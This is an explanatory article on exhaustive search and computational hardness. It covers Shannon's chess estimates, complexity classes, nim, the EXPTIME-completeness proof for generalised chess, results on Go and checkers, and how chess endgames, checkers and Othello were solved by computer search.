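# Can a general problem solver be efficient? Exhaustive search and computational hardness

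## What separates solving a problem in principle from solving it in practice?

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory a problem requires, whichever program is used to solve it. For many problems, a program that tries or rules out every possibility in turn is certain to reach the answer eventually. This method, called exhaustive search or brute force, is easy to write down and works on problems as different as chess, timetabling, codebreaking, and the search for a mathematical proof of a given length. For most of these problems it is useless in practice, because no physical computer could get through all the possibilities. Such a program is an unbounded solution, meaning that it is fully specified and would be correct on a machine with unlimited computing power.

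A general problem solver would be a single program that solves any problem, or at least any problem in some very broad class. Exhaustive search shows that such programs exist. It is much harder to say whether one could be fast enough to use, and the answer depends on what makes a problem hard.

### Perfect chess by exhaustive search

Chess is the standard example. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described a way to play it perfectly in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The player lists every legal move from the current position, then every legal reply to each of those moves, and continues until every line of play has ended. Every line ends because the game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon says the longest possible game is 6,350 moves.

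The program labels each final position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, then works backwards. Suppose White is to move one step before the end. If at least one move leads to a White win, the position is a win for White. If every move leads to a Black win, it is a win for Black. Otherwise it is a draw. The same rule applies with the colours swapped when Black is to move. The program repeats this process until it reaches the current position, then picks a move that leads to the best result available.

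Aviezri Fraenkel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute of Science, works through a much smaller case in *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess* (1996). Two players start from the number 8 and take turns subtracting 1, 2 or 3, and whoever reaches 0 wins. Solving the game takes nine labels, marking each number from 0 to 8 as a win or a loss for the player about to move. The number 0 is a loss because the other player has just reached it. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are wins because the player can move straight to 0, and 4 is a loss because every move leaves the opponent one of those three. It follows that 5, 6 and 7 are wins, since each allows a move to 4, and that 8 is a loss for whoever starts, since every move leaves 5, 6 or 7.

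Shannon estimated how long a machine would take to play chess by exhaustive search. He assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 continuations. Forty moves by each side then give about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play. He wrote that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. That greatly understates the time, since 10¹²⁰ microseconds is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. By comparison, the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

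Most of that work is repetition, because many different games pass through the same position. Shannon therefore considered a dictionary that lists the correct move for each possible position. He estimated the number of positions as 64!/(32!·(8!)²·(2!)⁶), which is the number of ways to place all 32 chessmen on 64 squares when identical men are interchangeable, and rounded it to 10⁴³. Gourion (2021), in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion*, calculates the formula's value as 4.63 × 10⁴² and explains why the estimate is rough. The estimate leaves out positions with fewer than 32 men and positions with promoted pawns, and it includes many arrangements, especially of pawns, that no game could produce.

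The computer scientist John Tromp got a better figure by sampling. He drew positions at random from a set of about 8.73 × 10⁴⁵ that contains every legal one. For each position drawn, he and his helpers produced either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game does, as he describes in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*. Two samples of a million positions each gave a combined estimate of (4.822 ± 0.028) × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, which he reported in the discussion thread *On the number of chess positions*. Cutting out the repetition reduces the work by a factor of roughly 10⁷⁵, but a machine that labels one position per microsecond would still need about 1.5 × 10³¹ years to label them all.

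### How cost grows with size

How much a faster machine helps depends on how quickly the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. With a thousand times more computing, a program that needs n² steps can solve problems about 32 times as large, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps can increase n by only about 10.

| Steps available | Largest n when the cost is n² | Largest n when the cost is 2ⁿ |
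|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1,000,000 | 39 |
| 10¹⁵ | about 31,600,000 | 49 |

If a program's running time grows with the square of its input size, a computer 1,000 times faster lets it handle inputs about 32 times as large in the same time, since the square root of 1,000 is about 31.6. If each added unit of input doubles the running time, the same computer can handle only about ten more units, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Chess also grows exponentially. Each further move by both sides multiplies the lines of play by about 1,000, so a computer 1,000 times faster can search one move further ahead.

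A running time is polynomial if it grows like n² or n³, with a fixed exponent, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ, with n as the exponent. In a reader's note in the mathematics magazine Plus (2006), Fraenkel compares the two at n = 299. 299² is 89,401, while 2²⁹⁹ is larger than the number of particles in the observable universe, which is something like 10⁸⁵. Computer scientists therefore call a problem tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time, and intractable if none does. They usually measure worst-case complexity, which is how the running time for the hardest instance of each size grows as the size increases.

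### P, NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME

The theory sorts problems into classes by the resources they require. To keep the comparison clean it mostly deals with problems whose answer is yes or no. Four classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Whether a road map has a route from one town to another shorter than 100 kilometres is in P.
- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers a program can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. An example is whether some tour of 500 cities is shorter than a given length. Finding such a tour may be very hard, but anyone who receives one can add up the distances. A procedure that does this kind of checking is a verifier.
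- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2 raised to some polynomial in n.

The difference between NP and the larger classes is easiest to see in games. A question in NP has the form "is there a tour such that...?", and one such tour proves that the answer is yes. A question about a game has the form "is there a move for White such that, for every reply, there is a move for White such that...?", and so on to the end. One line of play can't prove that White wins, because Black might play differently. A proof has to cover every reply, and it can be exponentially long.

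Each class contains the one before it. A problem in P is in NP because a verifier can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. A problem in NP is in PSPACE because a program can try every possible piece of evidence in turn, reusing the same memory each time. A problem in PSPACE is in EXPTIME because a program with a polynomial amount of memory has at most exponentially many memory states, and it would loop forever if it repeated one.

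Mathematicians have proved that P and EXPTIME, the two ends of this chain, differ. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns established in 1965 and which shows that programs given enough extra time can always solve additional problems. At least one of the three steps from P to EXPTIME must therefore add problems, but nobody has proved which. Most researchers believe, without proof, that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved quickly. They believe this mainly because decades of attempts to find fast programs for the hardest problems in NP have failed.

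The belief that P ≠ NP may be closer to a proof than it was. On 23 November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI separately published AI-produced proofs of a related conjecture that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and concerns calculations built from additions and multiplications. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independent proof-checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof. But according to the company's own notes, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, no human mathematician had checked it. Even a correct proof would leave P versus NP open, as it still was in late November 2026. Scott Aaronson, a leading complexity theorist, wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. According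 to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Varun Kanade of Oxford expects that such a proof would probably take new approaches.

Much of the theory compares problems using reductions, which are fast translations of one problem into another. Suppose a program can tell, from a list of who knows whom at a party, whether some group of 20 guests all know each other. Swapping "knows" and "does not know" throughout the list lets the same program tell whether some group of 20 guests are all strangers to each other. The swap is quick, so a fast program for the first problem gives a fast program for the second, and the first is at least as hard as the second.

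A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The party problem, for groups of any size, and the short tour problem are both NP-complete, so a fast program for either would yield a fast program for every problem in NP. Similarly, if an EXPTIME-complete problem had a polynomial-time program, every problem in EXPTIME would have one, and P would equal EXPTIME. The two classes are known to differ, so every EXPTIME-complete problem is provably intractable, without relying on any unproved belief.

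### What a hardness result leaves open

Such results apply only to families of problems that grow without limit. Ordinary chess has a fixed number of positions, so a finite table could answer every question about it in a fixed time. By the definitions above, that makes chess easy, even though the table would have about 10⁴⁴ entries. This is why theorists study a generalised game, with one board for every size n. Fraenkel accepts in his note for Plus that 8 × 8 chess might still have an easy perfect strategy that somehow depends on the number 8, though he thinks this unlikely.

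The results also concern the worst case. A problem lies outside P if every fast program fails on some of its instances, even if most instances are easy. Chess, for example, has some easy endgames. Shannon recounts that in 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that played king and rook against a lone king and always forced checkmate. It followed explicit rules, so it did not need to search through the possible games.

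A program's growth rate also doesn't determine whether it is fast enough at the input sizes someone cares about. Suppose one program takes n¹⁰ steps, which is polynomial, and another takes 1.001ⁿ, which is exponential. At n = 1,000 the polynomial program needs 10³⁰ steps, far too many for any computer, while the exponential one needs about three. The exponential program becomes the slower one only at n of about 117,000, when both need around 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps and neither can be run. Examples this lopsided are mostly artificial. The polynomial programs that people actually write tend to have small exponents, which is a large part of why the convention of treating polynomial time as efficient has lasted.

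### Nim, a huge game with an easy answer

Fraenkel (2006) disputes the usual explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible games. His counterexample is nim, in which players take turns removing one or more tokens from any one of several piles. Whoever takes the last token wins.

For piles of 3, 4 and 5, exhaustive search would label all 120 positions that can arise (4 × 5 × 6, since each pile may also be empty). A shorter method begins by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column.

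| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s in the column | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play. Here the count for the twos is odd, so the player about to move can win by making every count even. Only the pile of 3 has a 1 in the twos column. Removing two tokens from it turns 011 into 001 and leaves piles of 1, 4 and 5. If the opponent then takes the whole pile of 5, the player wins by reducing the 4 to 1. The opponent must take one of the two remaining tokens, and the player takes the last.

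The rule works for any number of piles. A player who faces all-even counts must change exactly one pile, which changes at least one binary digit and so makes at least one count odd. A player who faces an odd count can always make every count even by choosing a pile with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping that pile's digit in every odd column. The leftmost digit that changes goes from 1 to 0, so the pile gets smaller and the move is legal. An empty table has all-even counts, so the player who keeps restoring even counts takes the last token.

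Fraenkel's large example of nim has 140 piles with up to 140 tokens in each. It has 141¹⁴⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, positions, against fewer than 10⁴⁵ for chess. It also has more lines of play, since there are 140! orders, more than 10²⁴¹, in which to remove whole piles one at a time. Yet each pile size takes at most eight binary digits, so finding the right move requires checking at most 1,120 digits and doing a little bookkeeping. Fraenkel says a computer would need a few seconds at most. Well before modern computers, Westinghouse exhibited a machine at the New York World's Fair that played nim perfectly.

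The subtraction game also has a shortcut. Its losing positions are the multiples of 4, so a player only needs to divide the current number by 4 and subtract the remainder. If the starting number had 100 digits, labelling every position would be infeasible, but the division would still take only a few minutes by hand.

Nim can be solved efficiently because its piles do not affect one another, so a player can describe each by a single number and combine the numbers at the end. Fraenkel credits the classical theory of such games with providing a polynomial strategy for games whose full map of positions is exponentially large. He also warns that the method is fragile, and that small changes to the rules can make the analysis considerably harder. Chess differs from Nim by more than small changes, since pieces capture one another, positions can recur, each player moves only their own pieces, and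 the board does not split into independent parts except in a few endings with kings and pawns.

Those differences are reasons to suspect that chess has no shortcut, but neither they nor the figure of 10¹²⁰ proves it. A proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein gave such a proof in 1981 for chess on boards of growing size.

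## Why does perfect play in generalised chess need exponential time?

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's 1981 theorem is that deciding who wins at chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete, and therefore provably intractable.

### The theorem

*Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey by Demaine and Hearn, describes the version of chess that the theorem covers. Each side has one king, and the numbers of queens, rooks, bishops and pawns grow with the board. The proof doesn't need knights. The input is a starting position, which can be any arrangement of pieces, and the question is whether White, moving first, can force checkmate. Perfect play depends on the answer, since a perfect player never moves from a won position to one that is not won. The fifty-move rule does not apply, so a game can go on for ever.

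Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's title claims that a perfect strategy "requires time exponential in n". EXPTIME-completeness by itself guarantees a lower bound of the form 2^(n^c), for some fixed c above zero. For any program, there are infinitely many positions on which it either gives a wrong answer or takes more than 2^(n^c) steps.

### Exponential time is enough

A square is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, so it has 13 possible states. The board has n² squares and either player may be about to move, which gives at most 2·13^(n²) positions. For n = 8 this is about 4 × 10⁷¹, far more than Tromp's estimate of 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, because it includes illegal positions such as boards with thirty kings. Tracking castling and en passant multiplies the count by a comparatively small factor.

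Shannon's method works backwards from the end of every game, but without the fifty-move rule some games have no end. A program can work in passes instead:

1. Mark every position in which Black is in checkmate as a win for White.
2. Go through all the positions. If White is to move, mark the position if at least one move leads to a position marked in an earlier pass. If Black is to move, mark it if Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a position marked in an earlier pass.
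3. Repeat step 2 until a pass marks nothing new.

Every pass but the last marks at least one new position, so there are at most about as many passes as positions. Each pass examines the legal moves from every position. A position has at most about 4n³ legal moves, since there are at most n² pieces and even a queen can reach fewer than 4n squares. The total is therefore at most about 16n³·13^(2n²) steps. The exponent is a polynomial in n, so the problem is in EXPTIME.

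White can't force a win from any position left unmarked, because Black can always keep the game among the unmarked ones. Running the program again with the colours swapped finds the wins for Black, and the remaining positions are draws.

Fraenkel points out that in games where positions can recur, knowing which positions are won is not enough to win them. With a king and queen against a lone king, White can move the queen around for ever, always keeping a won position but never giving checkmate. His remedy is to attach a counter to the positions. Here the counter can be the number of the pass that marked each position. If White always moves to a position with a lower number, checkmate gets closer with every move.

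### How a small board can hold a long computation

The lower bound requires showing that chess is at least as hard as every other problem in EXPTIME. A position on an n × n board takes only about 4n² bits to write down, while a computation in EXPTIME can run for 2ⁿ steps and fill a comparable amount of memory. The connection between the two is alternation, which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer set out in *Alternation* (1981).

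An alternating machine is an imaginary computer that can branch into several next states at once. At some branch points it succeeds if at least one branch succeeds, and at others only if all of them do. In chess, White's turns are like the first kind of branch point and Black's are like the second. Chandra and colleagues proved that an alternating machine with polynomial memory can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve in exponential time.

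Half of this result follows from applying the marking procedure above to the machine's states instead of chess positions. The other half turns a long computation into a game. The complete record of an ordinary machine's run can be laid out as a grid, with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. For a run of 2ᵐ steps, the grid is far too large to write out. But the machine works on only one cell at a time and moves to a neighbouring cell between steps, so the content of any cell depends only on that cell and its two neighbours in the previous row.

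White claims that the run ends with the answer yes, which means that a particular cell in the last row has a particular content. To support this, White states the contents of the three cells before it. Black disputes one of the three, White states the contents of the three cells before that one, and they continue this way back to the first row. The first row is the machine's input, so the players can check it directly.

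If White's original claim is false, at least one of the three statements supporting it is also false. Black can dispute a false statement at every step until they reach the first row, where it can be seen to be false. If the original claim is true, White wins by telling the truth throughout. White therefore has a winning strategy exactly when the machine answers yes.

The players only have to remember which cell they are arguing about and what White says is in it. For a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the game's position fits in about 200 binary digits plus a few symbols, although the game may last 2¹⁰⁰ rounds.

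### Games played on formulas

Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra turned this kind of contest into simple games in 1979. They were the first to prove that a combinatorial game is EXPTIME-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in EXPTIME, according to Demaine and Hearn. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein started from one of these games, called G₃.

In G₃ each player owns some true-or-false variables and must flip exactly one of them on each turn. Each player also has a losing formula, which is a list of clauses. A clause is a set of up to 12 conditions, such as "x₁ is true and y₂ is false", and the formula holds if all the conditions in at least one clause hold. A player loses if their own formula holds after their own move.

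For example, suppose player I owns x₁ and x₂ and player II owns only y. Player I loses after any move that leaves x₂ true and x₁ false. Player II loses after any move that leaves all three variables true. At the start, x₁ and x₂ are false, y is true, and player I moves first.

| Move | x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | false | true |
| Player I flips x₁ | true | false | true |
| Player II has to flip y | true | false | false |
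| Player I flips x₂ | true | true | false |
| Player II has to flip y | true | true | true |

Player II loses. If y had started false, player II would never lose, because player I can make x₁ and x₂ both true only after an even number of moves, and player II's next flip would then always make y false. If player I plays carefully, that game goes on for ever.

Three variables allow only eight combinations of values, but 200 variables allow 2²⁰⁰, and a player can flip the same variable repeatedly. The variables can therefore represent the memory of an alternating machine, with formulas that make a player lose for changing that memory in a way the machine's rules forbid.

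Stockmeyer and Chandra also described a physical game of this type, called Peek. A box holds a stack of plates with holes in them, and each plate can sit in one of two positions. Most plates belong to one player or the other. The players take turns sliding one of their own plates or passing, and the first to line up a hole through the whole stack wins. Each plate represents a variable, and each spot where holes might line up represents a clause.

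### Building the formula game out of chess pieces

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed how to convert any G₃ game into a chess position that White can win exactly when player I can win the G₃ game. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (Zhang, 2022) redraws their construction for a game with three variables and two clauses in each formula.

Each variable has its own small region of the board, called a controller, with a fixed number of pieces. White flips one of player I's variables by moving a rook inside that variable's controller, and Black does the same for player II's variables. Each controller has four exits, and the variable's current value determines which of them the queens inside can use.

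Corridors connect the exits to a separate region for each clause. If player II's losing formula holds after Black moves, all the conditions in one of its clauses are met. White's queens can then leave the controllers by the matching exits and travel up to that clause's region, and one of them can continue to the Black king, which sits in a block of immobile pieces. In Zhang's drawing, the queen enters this block at a3 and gives checkmate on d6. Black's queens have similar routes to the White king that open when player I's formula holds.

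The rest of the position leaves the players no useful alternative. *Regular Boardgames* (2017), a paper on a formal language for game rules, summarises the restrictions. The pawns block each other, and a player who lets an enemy pawn make a capture loses. Castling and en passant never arise, and neither does stalemate if both sides play well. With best play, either White wins or Black forces a draw by repetition.

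Each variable and clause adds only a modest amount to the board, so the board's size is polynomial in the size of the formulas and a program can write out the position quickly. A fast program for generalised chess would therefore give us a fast program for G₃ and, through G₃, for every problem in EXPTIME.

### Why no fast program can exist

The last step is the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some problems in EXPTIME have no fast program. Its proof is short.

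One problem in EXPTIME is to decide whether a program n symbols long answers "no" within 2ⁿ steps when given its own text as input. It is in EXPTIME because another program can run the given one for 2ⁿ steps and check whether it answers "no".

Now suppose that some program F solves this problem in n¹⁰ steps. n¹⁰ is smaller than 2ⁿ from n = 59 onwards, and adding meaningless comments to F's text can make it at least that long. Suppose F then receives its own text as input. If F answers "yes", then it did not answer "no", so the correct answer was "no". If F answers "no", it did so within 2ⁿ steps, so the correct answer was "yes". F is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists. The same argument works for any other polynomial, since 2ⁿ eventually overtakes all of them.

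A fast chess program could be used to build a program like F. The new program would translate the question about the program's text into an alternating computation, then into a game of G₃, and finally into a chess position for the chess program to solve. Each translation takes polynomial time. Since F can't exist, neither can the fast chess program. This makes the bound unconditional, and Demaine and Hearn call such results one of the few kinds of "true lower bounds in complexity theory".

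The same argument gives the size of the bound. The problem about program texts takes roughly 2ᵐ steps for a text of length m. If the translation produces a board at most mᵏ squares wide, chess needs roughly 2^(n^(1/k)) steps on boards of width n. A translation that produced smaller boards would give a larger exponent.

### How the rules about draws change the result

The argument depends on games that can last exponentially long, which the fifty-move rule prevents. A game on an n × n board has fewer than n² captures and fewer than n³ pawn moves, so if at most fifty moves separate one of these from the next, the game lasts no more than about 50(n³ + n²) moves. A program can then search one line of play at a time, reusing the same memory for each, so the problem is in PSPACE.

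James Storer proved in 1983 that deciding whether White can force checkmate within k moves is PSPACE-complete when k is polynomial in n. This is strong evidence that the problem is intractable, but not a proof, because nobody has shown that PSPACE differs from P. The unconditional bound therefore applies to a game without the fifty-move rule, which real chess has.

More generally, the complexity of a game tends to depend on how many players make decisions and on whether the rules limit its length. Demaine and Hearn mapped this pattern in *Constraint Logic*, and the chess problems that Zhang lists fit it:

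| | Length limited to a polynomial | No limit on length |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | NP-complete: Solo Chess, a puzzle in which every move is a capture | PSPACE-complete: helpmates, in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate |
| Two opponents | PSPACE-complete: checkmate within k moves | EXPTIME-complete: chess with no move limit |

The effect of a repetition rule on the complexity class depends on what happens when a position recurs. If repetition is a draw, as in ordinary chess, the class stays the same, because a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position by following the pass numbers downwards.

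The problem becomes harder if repeating a position loses the game, because a player must then know every earlier position, and that list can be exponentially long. John Michael Robson studied such games in *Combinatorial games with exponential space complete decision problems* (1984). According to a 2014 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, he proved that chess and checkers with this rule are complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

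### Go and checkers

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and remove enemy stones that they have completely surrounded. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980), in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard*, proved that finding the winner from an arbitrary n × n position is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. They constructed a position in which Black has almost surrounded a very large White group. White's only way out is through a network of narrow passages, where the players' choices correspond to choices in a formula game in which each variable is set only once. The result of the formula game determines whether the group survives, and therefore who wins at Go. Captures free up space, so a game of Go can in principle last much longer than the number of points on the board. They could not show that Go is in PSPACE because they had no polynomial limit on the length of a game.

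Robson proved in 1983 that Go under the Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete. His proof uses kos, places where the players could take turns capturing a single stone, with each recapture restoring the previous position. The Japanese rule forbids a player from recapturing immediately but allows it after a move elsewhere. A ko therefore works as a switch that the players can flip repeatedly, much like a variable in G₃.

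The superko rule, common in the United States and New Zealand, forbids a return to any earlier position. Go under this rule is in EXPSPACE, but its exact difficulty was still unknown at the time of the MIT lecture. The lecturer said that it is at least EXPTIME-hard, while Demaine and Hearn claim only PSPACE-hardness. Their more cautious claim is better supported, since they point out that Robson's proof depends on the Japanese rule. They also explain why his construction cannot show that superko Go is harder than EXPTIME. If all the changes on the board occur in kos, every move is reversible, and the game amounts to moving around a map of positions without visiting any twice. A program can solve such a game in time polynomial in the size of the map, which is exponential in the size of the board.

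Checkers follows the same pattern as chess. Fraenkel and four colleagues proved in 1978 that it is PSPACE-hard on n × n boards. It is PSPACE-complete if the rules allow only a polynomial number of moves between captures. Robson later proved that it is EXPTIME-complete without that limit.

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes Robson's construction for checkers. A king that steps back and forth between two squares represents a variable. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so a player can offer a piece and force the opponent to jump along a path that depends on the king's position. The player who wins this contest gains a few spare moves. A huge spiral of kings lies around the edge of the board, and the spare moves are enough to capture all the opponent's kings in it. The winner then has more than enough kings to clear the rest of the board.

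### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no information about the 8 × 8 board, and its bound can be weak even on much larger boards. If c were one half, the bound 2^(n^c) would be only 1,024 steps for n = 100, while the marking procedure would take more than 2^(74,000). The number of steps actually needed could be anywhere between the two.

The proof also doesn't cover who wins from a natural starting position on a larger board. Each board size n has only one such position, whereas the proof needs a different position for every formula game. Lichtenstein and Sipser note the same limitation for Go played from an empty board.

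The theorem also does not limit how well a program can play without playing perfectly. It guarantees that every fast program gets some positions wrong, but those may be positions like the ones Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built, with queens in corridors between blocked pawns. A program could misjudge all of these and still play well in actual games.

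## How far has exhaustive search got?

Everything known about perfect play on the ordinary chessboard comes from search. Programs have worked out the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns. A team at the University of Alberta solved checkers in 2007, and in 2023 a researcher in Tokyo claimed to have solved Othello. All of these efforts used methods that skip most lines of play and still prove the result.

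### Weak and strong solutions

A game can be solved to different degrees. The usual definitions, as Takizawa (2023) gives them in *Othello is Solved*, are:

- A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone has proved the result of perfect play from the starting position, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. Hex on large boards is an example. The first player can always win, but nobody knows how.
- A game is weakly solved if there is also a strategy that secures this result from the start, and following it takes only a reasonable amount of computing.
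- A game is strongly solved if the result is known for every position that can arise.

A weak solution can ignore any position that its own strategy avoids. If perfect play leads to a draw, it only has to guarantee at least a draw, so it can miss a win after the opponent blunders.

| Game | Possible positions | Solved? | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awari | 10¹² | Strongly | Draw |
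| Connect Four | 10¹⁴ | Strongly | First player wins |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Weakly | Draw |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | Weakly (claimed) | Draw |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | No | Unknown |

### How to skip work without losing the proof

Programs build chess endgame tables by working backwards from checkmate, as in the marking procedure for n × n chess, one combination of pieces at a time. A capture leaves fewer pieces, and a promotion leaves fewer pawns. If the program starts with the combinations that have the fewest pieces and, among those of equal size, the fewest pawns, it will already have the tables it needs for captures and promotions.

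Symmetry removes more positions. In an ending with king and queen against king, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference, so the program can assume that the lone king stands on one of ten squares instead of 64. That leaves at most 60 squares for the other king and 62 for the queen, or 37,200 arrangements instead of about 238,000. Pawns move in only one direction, so when they are on the board, only the left-right reflection still works.

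Merging repeated positions saves far more, a factor of roughly 10⁷⁵ in chess by the earlier estimates. But a draw by repetition depends on earlier moves, so two routes to the same position may have different results. The checkers team had to develop a better algorithm to handle this.

Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that can't affect the answer. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw and is now considering another. If Black has a winning reply to the second move, White can reject that move without looking at Black's other replies.

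The saving is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose every position has 35 legal moves and a program looks four moves ahead, two for each side. There are 35⁴ = 1,500,625 end positions. To establish the exact score, the program has to prove two things:

1. White can get at least this score. The proof needs one good move for White at each turn, but must cover every reply by Black, so it has 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 1,225 end positions.
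2. Black can stop White from getting more. This proof must cover every move by White but needs only one good reply to each, so it has 35 × 1 × 35 × 1 = 1,225 end positions.

Both proofs include the line in which both sides play their chosen moves, so the total is 1,225 + 1,225 − 1 = 2,449, or about one end position in 600.

Alpha-beta reaches this minimum only if it always examines the best move first, which would require already knowing the answer. With the worst move ordering, it examines all 1,500,625. Programs therefore use heuristics to guess which moves are best. A bad guess slows the search but can't make the result wrong.

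To look d moves ahead, a program must examine 35ᵈ end positions without pruning and, at best, about 2 × 35^(d/2) with it. At best, then, pruning halves the exponent, and the program can look about twice as far ahead with similar work. At depth 8 the minimum is 3,001,249 positions, about twice the count at depth 4 without pruning. But 35^(d/2) is about 5.9ᵈ, so each further move still multiplies the work by almost six.

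### Chess endgames, one piece at a time

Storage for complete endgame tables grows about a hundredfold or more with each extra piece. The figures below are for Syzygy, the most compact of the widely used formats.

| Pieces | Positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 × 10¹² | 160 GB |
| 7 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1,500 to 2,000 TB (estimate) |

Researchers had computed tables for individual seven-piece endings earlier, but the first nearly complete set dates from 2012. The news site Chessdom reports that two programmers, Zakharov and Makhnychev, computed it in six months on Moscow State University's Lomonosov supercomputer. They left out endings with six pieces against a lone king, where the results are rather obvious. ChessOK's *Welcome to the online 7-man tablebases* puts the total at more than 500 trillion positions, not counting mirrored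 and rotated copies.

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first truly complete set of seven-piece chess tablebases in 2018. It took five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory, according to revoof's Lichess announcement, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The tables use about 0.35 bits per position. The Lomonosov tables are several times larger, at 140 TB according to Chessdom or 100 TB according to revoof. One reason is that they record the number of moves to checkmate, while the Syzygy tables record only the result and the distance to the next capture, pawn move or mate.

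Some of these endings are very long. *Chess Endgame Records* (Haworth, 2013) lists a position with king, queen and pawn against king, rook, bishop and knight in which White mates on move 549. In another, 1,034 half-moves pass before the winning side can make a capture, though the fifty-move rule would make the game a draw long before then.

Haworth also noticed that the longest mate grew about tenfold for every three extra pieces. Extrapolating from this, he estimated a 90 per cent chance that some eight-piece mate takes at least 1,000 moves. The longest eight-piece win known by early 2023 takes 584 moves. Marc Bourzutschky found it in 2022, but the search is incomplete, so a longer one may exist.

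Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas have since published tables for part of the eight-piece endings. Lichess' *Op1* describes the set, which consists of positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, so every move without a capture leads to another position in the set, and every capture leads to the seven-piece tables. The set can therefore be solved without the rest of the eight-piece endings. It contains only 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. The files take up 63 TiB.

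De Man has written a program that could in principle produce the full set on ordinary hardware. Writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, he reported that he had made two of the 2,520 tables by May 2026. The one for king and four knights against king and two rooks took 5 hours and 40 minutes. He expects the largest tables without pawns to take about 12 days each, and the largest with one pawn about a month. He thinks the full set is unlikely to be completed soon, if ever. The main obstacle is finding someone to store two petabytes of data.

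### Checkers and Othello

Jonathan Schaeffer's team in Alberta searched checkers forwards from the start of the game and combined this with tables built backwards from the end. They began in 1989 and took seven years to build tables of all positions with up to eight pieces. IEEE Spectrum reports that Schaeffer suspended the work in 1997 for lack of computing power. When the team resumed in 2001, it rebuilt the same tables in a month. By 2005 it had covered every position with up to ten pieces, 39 trillion in all, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes.

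The forward search had to connect the starting position to these tables. A heuristic program scored each position, and the team at first treated every score beyond a threshold as a win or a loss. Once they had completed the outline of a proof on that assumption, they raised the threshold and repaired the gaps. They repeated this until the proof relied on no heuristic scores. They also reduced about 300 three-move openings to 19 by pruning and eliminating duplicate positions.

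The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions. Together with the tables, it covered about one in every 3.6 million possible checkers positions. The others remain unsolved because the proof did not require solving them.

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any straight row of the opponent's discs between it and another disc of the same colour. Hiroki Takizawa, of the company Preferred Networks, started from the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images once. Takizawa used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the result of each, then picked 2,587 positions. If the estimates for these were all right, the game had to be a draw.

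Proving the estimates required solving about 1.5 billion positions that lie 14 moves further on. To do this, Edax examined 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, out of about 10²⁸ in the whole game. At the speed Takizawa gives, one 3 GHz processor core would need about 1,300 years to do the same work. The search confirmed all 2,587 estimates. Much of the work was on positions where one side was clearly ahead, because a proof has to refute bad moves as well as good ones.

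The main doubt about such a result is whether the computation went wrong. Takizawa considers hardware faults unlikely, since most of the machines had error-correcting memory, and thinks an isolated error would almost certainly not change the result from a draw. That argument is weaker for a bug in the modified Edax, which could affect many positions in the same way. He published the software and raw results so others can check them, ideally with a different program.

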